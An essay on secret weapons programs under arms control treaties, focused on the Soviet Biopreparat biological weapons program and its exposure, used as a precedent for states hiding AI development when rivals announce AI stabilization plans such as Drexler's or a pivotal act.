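# Secret weapons programs under arms control treaties as a precedent for hidden AI racing

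## Secret weapons programs, treaties and AI stabilization plans

Several governments have accepted arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit or give up a class of weapons, and gone on building those weapons in secret. The largest known case is the Soviet biological weapons program, which did much of its work inside a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat. Germany rearmed secretly in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, Iraq and Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors, and Syria left parts of its chemical weapons program off the list it gave inspectors. These were covert programs, meaning weapons or AI development that a state conceals while publicly denying it or accepting limits on it. The term doesn't cover ordinary military secrecy such as the Manhattan Project, which the United States hid but had never promised not to pursue.

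The history of secret weapons programs bears on AI because some proposals for living with very powerful AI depend on how rival governments respond. In a stabilization plan, a leading state or coalition announces that it will use advanced AI, or limits on AI, to prevent any actor from building or using dangerous AI. A rival can then stop its own program, race openly, or engage in hidden AI racing by claiming to have stopped while continuing in secret. Hidden racing may well be the worst outcome for the state that announced the plan, because in an open race it can at least see roughly how far along the rival is.

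The Hoover Institution (2024), a policy research center at Stanford University, has already published one such plan. It proposes that the United States work with allies on "coalition intelligence and defense" using frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The proposal describes this agenda as defensive, but it also states the aim of securing "democratic advantage". A reader in Beijing will probably notice that phrase first.

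### What a treaty asks of its parties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet program violated, is a useful example because its demands are short. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The treaty entered into force in March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons, so a state could lawfully keep a stockpile.

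Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, as reprinted by National Academies Press, bans agents and toxins only if they are "of types and in quantities" that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine. Whether that culture breaks the treaty depends on its quantity and purpose, and outsiders cannot determine its purpose from a photograph.

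Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply, and on-site inspection is a familiar example. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy, describes how important inspection was in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would require on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' estimates. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year excluded underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

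Four other terms recur in this field.

- **National technical means** are ways of monitoring that a state can use without the other's permission. A reconnaissance satellite that photographs missile silos is one.
- **Safeguards** are the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. An inspector counts the fuel assemblies at a reactor, for instance, and compares the count with the operator's books.
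- A **declaration** is a state's own list of the sites, stocks or equipment that an agreement covers, such as the inventory of chemical weapons that Syria submitted in 2013.
- **Dual-use** technology serves both civilian and military purposes. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

Routine inspections mostly start from the sites a state declares, so they miss an undeclared site unless a satellite, an intercepted message or an informant points to it. Satellites are less useful when equipment is dual-use, because a weapons plant and a vaccine plant can look the same from above. Inspectors then need to enter the building, but the War on the Rocks article discusses an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the openness that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike in a later war. An honest state may therefore have good reason to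 turn inspectors away, which a dishonest state can use as an excuse.

AI seems to fall somewhere between missiles and biological weapons in how easily a treaty could be verified. Like a missile silo, a large training cluster is a physical installation, with thousands of chips and a heavy demand for power. But the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

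### Drexler's proposal: AI services for defense

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, set out the first of the two stabilization ideas. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes thinking of advanced AI as a growing stock of services that each perform a bounded task, rather than the common picture of a single mind with goals of its own. His standard example is machine translation, which takes in text and produces text, and whose task ends there however much the system knows about the world. Because developing new services is itself one of the services, AI research can speed itself up without any one system rewriting itself, and the people in charge can test each product before they use it. Autonomous agents are still possible, as one kind of product among others.

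The part that concerns rival states comes late in the report, where Drexler asks how a world with such services could stay secure even if someone builds a hostile superintelligent agent. His answer has four components:

1. AI systems play attackers and defenders against each other in simulation, with the simulated physics tilted toward the attackers and the defenders given far larger resources, until the designers know what a safe margin looks like.
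2. Security services that embody the results go into place before the threat appears.
3. Continuing surveillance of physical activity sets reliable upper limits on what any untrustworthy actor could be capable of.
4. Security measures with ample resources stand ready to block whatever the surveillance picks up.

Drexler calls the outcome an AI-stable world, and he acknowledges that he sketches it without explaining how to reach it. He also sets aside how people and governments would perceive the project. One of his headings reads "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities", and that claim depends heavily on the word "unopposed". If rivals do oppose the preparation, or secretly prepare something themselves, the argument needs another step.

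His later essays try to supply it. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, from December 2024, describes the great powers coordinating and verifying their deployment of defenses while each keeps its autonomy. *Coercive Cooperation*, a later essay, tabulates stylized payoffs for two powers that each choose between defensive cooperation and domination. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates while the other cooperates, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both try to dominate, each faces a gamble somewhere between those extremes, which Drexler writes as "±100?".

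Drexler takes the table to show that informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate. That conclusion depends on the confidence. If the gamble has even odds, and so is worth about 0, a state does better by pursuing domination whatever the other side does. It gets 100 instead of 95 if the other side cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if the other side pursues domination. The temptation to cheat a cooperating partner is small, only 5 points, but the fear of being cheated is enormous. A state gets the 100 by secretly pursuing domination while the other side believes the deal is holding, so cooperation is the better choice only if each side can expect to catch the other in time. Drexler's remedy is what he calls structured transparency, arrangements that reveal specific facts to a rival and protect the rest. He may be right that AI will make such arrangements much better, but for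 now that is a hope about future technology, and the whole scheme depends on it.

### The pivotal act

The second idea is older in AI safety circles and much blunter. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), first defines the term as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, according to the entry, researchers were using it for good events that upset the current gameboard, meaning events that decisively settle a win or make one much more likely. Curing cancer does not count because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. The candidates include raising human intelligence far above its present ceiling, running copies of human researchers at very high speed, and using a limited AI to prevent any hostile superintelligence from arising.

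Only the last of these is directly about stopping other people, and it is usually the sense meant in arguments about racing. This section uses that narrower sense, in which a pivotal act is a single decisive action, usually by the first holder of very powerful AI, that prevents others from building dangerous AI.

The argument for a pivotal act has three steps. Unaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. If the first group to build a safe system leaves other projects running, one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. The first group should therefore shut the others down. The best-known attack on this argument is *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch accepted the first two steps with a small amendment and rejected the third. He argued that a developer with extraordinary capabilities could demonstrate them to neutral outsiders,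 and that governments could then regulate with far broader consent. He thought humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but that AI developers were the wrong people to plan their use.

### Why outsiders may see a threat

Critch's list of methods for a pivotal act includes hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and bargaining under the threat of either. He predicted that merely intending such an act would do damage long before anyone carried it out, because competitors would come to fear for their physical safety and would race harder to keep some control over the future. His essay is about companies, and he based it on reasoning and personal observation without testing the prediction against history. He also did not address whether frightened competitors would race openly or in secret.

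Drexler's plan is gentler, and the threat in it is easier to miss. A rival's general staff would read that the defenders are to have arbitrarily large advantages in resources, and that surveillance is to cover any actor who might be untrustworthy, which the rival will assume includes itself. In a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler adds that massive defenses, together with verification, can "neutralize existing offensive systems". For a nuclear power, those systems include the missiles that deter an attack on it. If only the other side had defenses that made those missiles useless, that would be about as alarming as a new weapon.

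In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that its severity depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Drexler relies on Jervis and believes AI can improve both conditions, but that would describe the end state. During the build-up, a rival sees only that the other side's capacity to design and produce almost anything is growing very fast.

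Drexler wrote in *Coercive Cooperation* that under deep uncertainty, pursuing deterrence becomes indistinguishable in practice from pursuing superiority, and that no state willingly accepts subordination. He has also warned that a power that grew confident of winning an AI race might provoke a preemptive strike. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he rejected global control by a single AI agent partly because an attempt at it, open or stealthy, would provoke opposition from powerful actors. Unlike a pivotal act, his plan includes the rival as a party that both verifies and accepts verification, though the rival may not believe that it will have this role.

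### Cheating on a treaty and hiding from a threat

An analogy with secret weapons programs can conflate cheating on a treaty with hiding from a threat. A state that cheats on a treaty breaks a promise, and it conceals its program because exposure would lose it the benefits of the treaty, which might be the other side's restraint, trade, or good standing. A state that hides from a threat may have promised nothing. It fears what a rival has announced or shown it will do to such a program once it finds one.

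The remedies also differ. Better inspection makes a cheating state more likely to be caught, which may convince it that the weapon is not worth the risk. A state that is hiding from attack may respond to a stronger threat by hiding its work more carefully, because a secret site becomes more valuable as strikes on detectable sites become more likely.

When a stabilization plan is announced, rivals have not signed anything, so they cannot cheat on it in the strict sense. The same is true of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Strict cheating becomes possible once governments negotiate and sign limits on AI.

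The five historical cases differ in how much each state was cheating on a treaty and how much it was hiding from a threat. The Soviet program is the nearest to pure cheating, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the outset and no rival was threatening to bomb its laboratories. Syria's incomplete declaration is also cheating, though on a promise it made in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. Germany belongs in between, because it signed the Treaty of Versailles under duress and then hid its rearmament from victors who could invade. The best evidence on hiding from a threat comes from Iraq, which pursued uranium enrichment in secret after Israeli aircraft destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981. But Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was also cheating. Iran has safeguards obligations and faces open talk of attack, and its motives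 are so mixed that separating them is largely guesswork.

None of the five cases involves a state with no treaty obligations that turned to secret work because a rival published a plan, though such a case would be the most useful here.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that announcing plans openly makes governments hide programs is true only if a government hid a program that, without the announcement, it would have dropped or pursued openly.

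The claim is stronger if secrecy began, or deepened sharply, soon after a rival declared its intentions, so timing is the first thing to check. It is stronger still if documents or defectors show that officials gave the declaration as their reason, or if the concealment fits the particular danger, as when a state keeps a visible facility for inspectors and builds a second one beyond the reach of bombers. The claim is weaker if rivals responded by racing openly or joining the plan, or if the program was already secret, which is fairly likely because governments hide weapons work by habit. A covert program that grew while the other side was disarming would be especially hard to reconcile with the claim, because there was no threat to hide from, or at most an imagined one.

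The incentive to hide AI work also depends on what a temporary lead is worth. The War on the Rocks article argues that two AI powers might plausibly trade information about their largest training runs if neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if a sudden scramble to catch up would hurt them more than concealment would help. Under those conditions, an open plan need not push anyone into hiding. But if the plan advertises permanent dominance, rivals have reason to believe that those conditions don't hold.

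Two problems limit what history can show. First, historians know only about the covert programs that someone discovered, and a government that quietly gave up after reading a rival's announcement leaves much less of a trail. A count of exposed programs therefore cannot show how often states hide them. Second, blaming openness requires comparing an announced plan with the same plan kept secret, and secret plans leak. Critch expected competitors to learn of the intention behind a pivotal act from departing staff, whatever the developer said in public. A rival that learns of the plan this way faces the same threat and also has evidence that the developer meant to conceal it.

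## Biopreparat: why and how the Soviet Union built it

The Soviet Union began its biological weapons program in 1928, long before a treaty outlawed such weapons, and its leaders wanted to keep the program secret. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to answer a gas or germ attack in kind. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the civilian leadership considered this a gross indiscretion, because Soviet propaganda held that only capitalist states kept such weapons. Biopreparat belonged to a second, much larger program, which Soviet leaders approved within weeks of the United Nations vote for the treaty outlawing biological weapons.

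### From the American renunciation to the treaty

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon unexpectedly announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. The Army destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign reporters, and the government began converting weapons laboratories to cancer research. In July 1969, Britain, which had given up its own weapons, had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, leaving chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union wanted one agreement covering both and criticized the British draft for nearly two years. In March 1971 it offered a similar draft of its own. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (The Press, 1971) called the reversal sudden.

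The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in Geneva on August 5, 1971, and the UN General Assembly approved the text on December 16 by 110 votes to none, according to Tuzmukhamedov's legal introduction to the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*. At the very end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program. Leitenberg (2014) gives this date in his testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. By then, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas had spent more than a decade interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists and had published a long history of the program. Moscow signed the treaty in April 1972 and founded Biopreparat in 1974. When it ratified, shortly before the treaty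 took effect in March 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and traces the order to create Biopreparat to a top-secret edict of 1971. If Leitenberg's date is right, Soviet leaders already had the final text of the treaty when they decided, and they knew it did not provide for inspectors.

### What the negotiators took out

Leitenberg told Congress that the American and Soviet negotiators had deleted two key provisions of the British draft, a ban on research and on-site verification. The original text, which CBW Events reprinted in its *July 2019 selections* (2019), supports his claim about the research ban. It would have prohibited "research aimed at production" of biological weapons. The final treaty instead bans developing them, without defining where research stops and development starts. A government could therefore work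 on dangerous organisms for years and claim, with some plausibility, that it had not yet developed anything.

The British draft's verification provisions were weaker than Leitenberg's wording suggests. They included no regular inspections, only investigations after a complaint. A country that believed someone had attacked it with biological weapons could go to the UN Secretary-General, who was to investigate without delay. A country that suspected another of making such weapons had to go to the Security Council, which would decide whether to ask for an investigation. All parties promised to cooperate with the investigators.

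The final treaty drops the automatic investigation. Parties consult one another, and if that fails they may take their evidence to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Britain was unhappy about this, refusing to sponsor the August draft and proposing changes with Canada, according to press headlines collected in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. That November, Greville Janner, a member of Parliament, asked whether the government would try to restore the Secretary-General's role in cases of alleged use (Hansard, 1971).

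But even the British version would probably not have exposed Biopreparat, because Soviet diplomats could have vetoed an investigation into secret production. Catching such a program would have required a standing right to visit suspicious sites, which nobody had proposed. Other treaties of the time had ways to check compliance. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the IAEA, that the Latin American nuclear-free zone had its own agency, and that the superpowers' agreements on strategic nuclear weapons relied on national technical means.

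### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

The ministries of Defense, Agriculture and Health each ran facilities in the expanded program, and Biopreparat was its new fourth main part. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization that made medicines, but it answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the military office that ran the whole biological weapons effort. Several institutes of the Academy of Sciences also contributed research.

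Biopreparat's civilian cover was believable because it was partly true. The Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make pharmaceuticals, dietary supplements and animal feed protein, so a new organization with fermenters and microbiologists did not seem unusual. About 15 percent of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was civilian, and managers told local people and ordinary employees about that part. Staff with more access learned of a program supposedly meant to defend the country against germ attack. Only people with a special authorization, called F clearance, learned that the purpose was offensive.

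Counts of the facilities vary. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 for research, development and production across all four parts, plus a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy chief before he moved to the United States, describes it in his memoir, *Biohazard*, as the hub of a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 more under various civilian covers. No official list exists, and the total depends partly on whether one counts factories that would have made weapons only in wartime.

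There were at least seven or eight of those factories, which Leitenberg calls mobilization plants. They stood ready, in anticipation of a major war with the United States, to begin very large-scale production within a year of the order. Because such a plant is dual-use, it is much easier to explain to a visitor than a bunker full of finished weapons.

Common estimates put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000 and the staff of the whole effort at up to about 65,000. The larger figure also includes the military institutes and other ministries' facilities, which by subtraction would have employed roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people. Neither figure is a count of the people who knowingly built weapons. At Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees held F clearance.

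### Why Moscow went ahead

Nobody outside Russia can document the motives directly. The records of the decision remain classified, and Zilinskas writes that none of the officers and officials who ran the program has spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat scientists, whose clearances did not cover top-level decisions.

The best-supported explanation begins with biologists who wanted money. Until 1964, Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the genetics accepted elsewhere, and a generation of Soviet biologists had learned his theories instead. Meanwhile, Western molecular biologists were getting close to genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist in his thirties with many Western contacts, understood how far behind his country was. He was also one of only two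 scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee.

In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. He is said to have modeled it on a physicist's 1938 memorandum that urged Stalin to build nuclear weapons in secret cities. He supposedly remarked that the party would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas concedes that the remark may be apocryphal. The account of the memorandum is also secondhand, because Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who described it, had only heard about it from friends at the Academy of Sciences. But the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed came close to a consensus that Ovchinnikov was the decisive lobbyist. The present director of his old institute has also said, with evident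 pride, that Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership to begin what the director calls biosecurity work.

The fear of falling behind was real, but it was mainly about science. Ovchinnikov probably turned it into a fear about weapons by arguing that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new pathogens. Several of the scientists thought he had no personal interest in weapons.

The military had to be persuaded, because in the late 1960s a faction in the Defense Ministry considered the old biological program ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas thinks the American renunciation might have strengthened this faction, since one of Washington's reasons was that biological weapons were not militarily useful. If so, Nixon's announcement at first helped the Soviet officials who wanted to do less. Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, who had run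 the program since the 1950s and believed in it, opposed them. Ovchinnikov's science gave him a reason to expand a program that others thought had stalled.

Brezhnev was unlikely to stop him, because he disliked military questions and left procurement to the Defense Ministry. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may even have welcomed the program, because it could reassure colleagues who opposed his efforts to improve relations with Washington. In 1971 Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo that the country would go along with the capitalists for a while to get their credits and technology, and would continue its "massive military programs".

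How the generals meant to use the weapons is much less clear. The delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Many of the scientists also guessed China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their shared border in 1969. But these are guesses, and the weak delivery systems are evidence against a clear war plan having driven the program. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, lists an out-of-control bureaucracy among the possible explanations but doubts that it can be the whole answer. It may still be a large part of the answer, because people outside the program could do little to question it.

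The low risk of being caught made all of this possible, though it doesn't explain why anyone wanted the weapons. Zilinskas counts the high probability of secrecy among six factors behind the decision, and Soviet planners had good reason to expect the program to stay secret. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history, quotes their verdict that Western intelligence on the program in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". The best evidence that inspection mattered comes from November 1986, when talks on a chemical weapons treaty raised the prospect of foreign inspectors visiting Soviet sites. Politburo papers from that month show members discussing the program, and they planned to destroy the stockpiles and keep the research. The prospect of inspections changed what Moscow was willing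 to keep in storage, which the Biological Weapons Convention's legal ban alone had not done in eleven years.

The remaining motive, and the one closest to the concern about rivals and stabilization plans, is the belief that the Americans were cheating. There is plenty of evidence that Soviet officials claimed this. All the former scientists in secret laboratories described compulsory briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was doing offensive work and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. When the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Some of the suspicion may have come from reading American publications as if they were Soviet. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article speculating about biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups.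 In Moscow, such an article in a military journal would almost always have meant official approval.

The people at the top may not have believed that the American program was continuing. Zilinskas argues that senior officers of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, had access to raw intelligence and must have known that the program was over, though they may not have passed this on. The GRU regularly exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff, which used the figures to win money from the Politburo. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence never found a place where the supposed American program could have been operating. Accusing the United States of cheating was also a convenient way to justify Soviet cheating. Most likely, many people lower down sincerely believed the accusation, and some of those above them found it useful.

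### The American disinformation operation

The United States had given Moscow a reason to believe it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American work on chemical and biological weapons. According to Wellerstein's notes on a talk by Leitenberg, Soviet observers had seen an American biological test in the Pacific, near Johnston Island, and the operation used a double agent to mislead them about which biological agent was tested.

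After Nixon's announcement, the operation began telling Moscow, again through a double agent, that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive program. No other part of the American government knew about this until the National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, while the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban the weapons. The operation had stopped by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether anyone tried to send Moscow a correction, and Wellerstein questions whether anyone would have believed one.

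Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish, but he concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He relies partly on Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which never mention the American messages. None of the former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials or senior program scientists he interviewed had heard of the messages. The surviving accounts of the scientists' lobbying don't mention them either.

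Other accounts are less definite. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified the double agent as Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general working for the Americans, and linked the timing of the false reports to a Soviet decision in January 1973 to intensify biological weapons work. Leitenberg's history, written with Zilinskas, also went further than his testimony two years later. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes the history as saying that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program. A review by the Federation of American Scientists reports that the book calls the operation a "horrendous mistake", and adds that the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended.

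These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Leitenberg's testimony concerns the decision to break the treaty, while the passage in the book concerns the size of one part of the program. A false report could have led Moscow to make more of a weapon it was going to make anyway.

The messages could also have had some influence on the decision itself. They went out between November 1969 and mid-1971, when Ovchinnikov was writing his memorandum and Smirnov was trying to win over skeptical officers. Zilinskas believes Smirnov argued that the Americans had merely moved their program into universities and private companies, and that GRU reports would have helped him. A report from a trusted source inside the GRU's own network would have been close to ideal for this purpose. Garthoff's date fits less well, because by January 1973 the operation had been over for about eighteen months and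 the main decision had been made a year earlier.

Leitenberg's evidence that the deception had no influence is also thin. His documents begin fifteen years after the decision, and the GRU officers and few generals most likely to have handled a double agent's reports have not talked. Supporting his view, the Soviet program was already four decades old, the biologists had their own reasons to expand it, and the GRU could exaggerate without American help. Zilinskas does not include the deception among his six factors. The deception probably did not cause the decision, but it may well have helped the advocates win the argument, and the evidence is too weak to support Leitenberg's "did not affect".

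The episode is a poor example of an open announcement leading a rival to arm in secret. Washington truthfully announced that it was disarming. If Soviet officials reacted to anything American, it was a weapons program they believed Washington was hiding.

### Who knew, and who could object

Soviet secrecy deceived foreigners, but it also kept most of the people at home who might have argued against the program from knowing about it. Zilinskas writes that the biological program was classified even more highly than the nuclear program, because it was about to become illegal and the nuclear one was not. Signing the treaty therefore made the program harder to criticize inside the Soviet government, because the added secrecy meant that fewer officials knew about it.

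Major weapons decisions normally involved party departments, defense ministries and dozens of research institutes, each with its own interests. Many of them had no part in the decision to expand the biological weapons program, some because they were unfamiliar with biotechnology and others because they lacked clearance. Even within the General Staff, probably only a few people knew that an expansion was under discussion. Leitenberg names three groups that kept the program going afterwards: a handful of senior scientists at the Academy, the 15th Directorate, and top officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons procurement.

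Lower-ranking scientists had little information about the treaty. The KGB kept two departments in every institute to control documents and communications. Pravda reported that the treaty had entered into force but did not print the provisions that said what it prohibited. Biopreparat scientists say nobody told them about the treaty, while their colleagues in the military institutes knew of it and heard that the Americans were violating it. Some of these claims of ignorance may be excuses made later. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, said that one would have had to be practically an infant not to understand what the work was for.

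Soviet leaders knew that the program existed but depended on its managers for the details. Politburo papers called it "Special Problems". By Mikhail Gorbachev's time, according to Wellerstein's notes, only about four people in the upper levels of the government knew the full story. Gorbachev was one of them, but Leitenberg found that military officials habitually lied to him and to the Politburo. Even when the leadership intervened, it had trouble getting its way. A timetable the Politburo discussed in 1986 allowed eighteen months for destroying the stockpiles, but the Defense Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989.

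## Biopreparat: how it was discovered and what exposure changed

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for more than fourteen years before a senior insider told Western governments about it. Those governments had suspected violations much earlier. In September 1975, six months after the treaty took effect, the Boston Globe reported that American satellites had photographed what looked like new or enlarged biological weapons plants. The sites included Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and Zagorsk, near Moscow. Analysts noticed tall incinerator stacks and refrigerated storage bunkers, but a cattle vaccine factory also burns infected waste and refrigerates its product.

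Vaccine research and weapons research can involve the same experiments, so sharper photographs would not have helped much. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how scientists at the Sanitary Technical Institute, which later moved to Kirov, developed a vaccine from harmless anthrax strains in the 1930s. They made the strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and the drugs together. The same change in a virulent strain would make infections caused by a weapon harder to treat, and the article infers that the Soviet Union may also have had resistant virulent strains.

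An intelligence agency could therefore learn only which sites to watch from satellite images. In a January 1984 report to Congress, the United States first formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. By then it also had evidence from an accident.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. Compound 19, a military compound in the city, contained an anthrax production plant. According to the usual account, given in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines then ran for several hours, and spores drifted over a nearby ceramics factory and the surrounding neighborhood.

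When the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, Moscow replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people can catch it from infected meat. Doctors could distinguish such cases from inhaled anthrax by finding out whether the infection had started in the victims' intestines or lungs. But the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, which also left the number of victims uncertain. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and one article put the toll as high as a thousand.

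Western scientists disagreed about the outbreak for more than a decade. American intelligence agencies concluded early on that the victims had inhaled spores from the compound. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier argued for ending the American weapons program, thought the meat story plausible after speaking with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. Two years later he helped bring some of them to the United States to present their case, which convinced only some of his colleagues.

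A second accusation from the same years had made many scientists wary of Washington's claims. The Reagan administration said that Soviet allies were spraying fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain", on villages in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others showed that the samples consisted largely of bee droppings, so scientists had good reason to distrust that accusation, although the government was right about Sverdlovsk.

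Physical evidence came from two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, who had kept autopsy notes and tissue samples out of the KGB's hands. In 1993 they and American colleagues published findings on 42 of the dead. The damage was concentrated in the chest lymph nodes, as expected if the victims had inhaled the spores.

Meselson also went to the city, with a team that included the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, and they published their results in Science in 1994. They assembled 77 cases from an official list of the dead, gravestones, hospital papers and interviews with survivors and families. They tried to establish where each victim had been during working hours in early April and plotted the locations on a map. Most fell in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Farther out along the same line, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in villages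 up to about 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that line on Monday, April 2, shortly before the first people fell ill.

If contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, the cases would have appeared where the meat was sold and eaten, and there is no reason why those places should line up with the wind on one particular day. The team concluded that an aerosol of anthrax spores had escaped from the compound, and their study ended the scientific argument. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, which used the outbreak to test a system for detecting germ attacks, puts the release at perhaps only several milligrams and reports 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths over 43 days.

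The map showed where the spores came from but not what the army was doing with them. A laboratory testing vaccines could, in principle, also have leaked a few milligrams. The study also came too late to expose anything, because Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, had already publicly blamed the military in 1992.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

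Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, and British and American officials debriefed him. Satellites had shown suspicious buildings, and the Sverdlovsk outbreak had pointed to one military compound. Pasechnik could explain that a supposedly civilian drug organization was doing much of the work, which institutes belonged to it, and what they were trying to make, none of which photographs or outbreak maps could have revealed.

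Ken Alibek, who arrived in the United States in 1992, knew the program from a more senior position, as Biopreparat's deputy chief. He could describe how the institutes fitted together and how the factories would switch to weapons production in a war. He also gave Western officials a second insider account, so they no longer depended on one man's word.

Both men had gaps in their knowledge. According to Zilinskas, Biopreparat's managers learned about the army's side of the program partly from military scientists who talked while working with them or in relaxed moments. Such secondhand knowledge is probably least reliable on how the weapons would have been used. Alibek wrote that the Soviet Union had prepared to load germs onto long-range missiles aimed at American cities, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for such missiles. He found evidence only of spray tanks for medium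 bombers and bomblets dropped from aircraft.

Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents together with their delivery systems. After nearly two decades of genetic engineering, however, the army's stockpile still contained only ordinary strains.

### Private protests

The United States and Britain responded with a joint protest asking the Soviet government to end the program. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March 1990, but according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, the two ambassadors in Moscow delivered it in mid-May. The later date fits better with Leitenberg's count of the meetings that followed, which begins in May. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, their foreign ministers, their ambassadors and other senior officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister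 as many as fifteen times, without success.

Gorbachev told Bush, Thatcher and Secretary of State James Baker that no such program existed. Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew otherwise.

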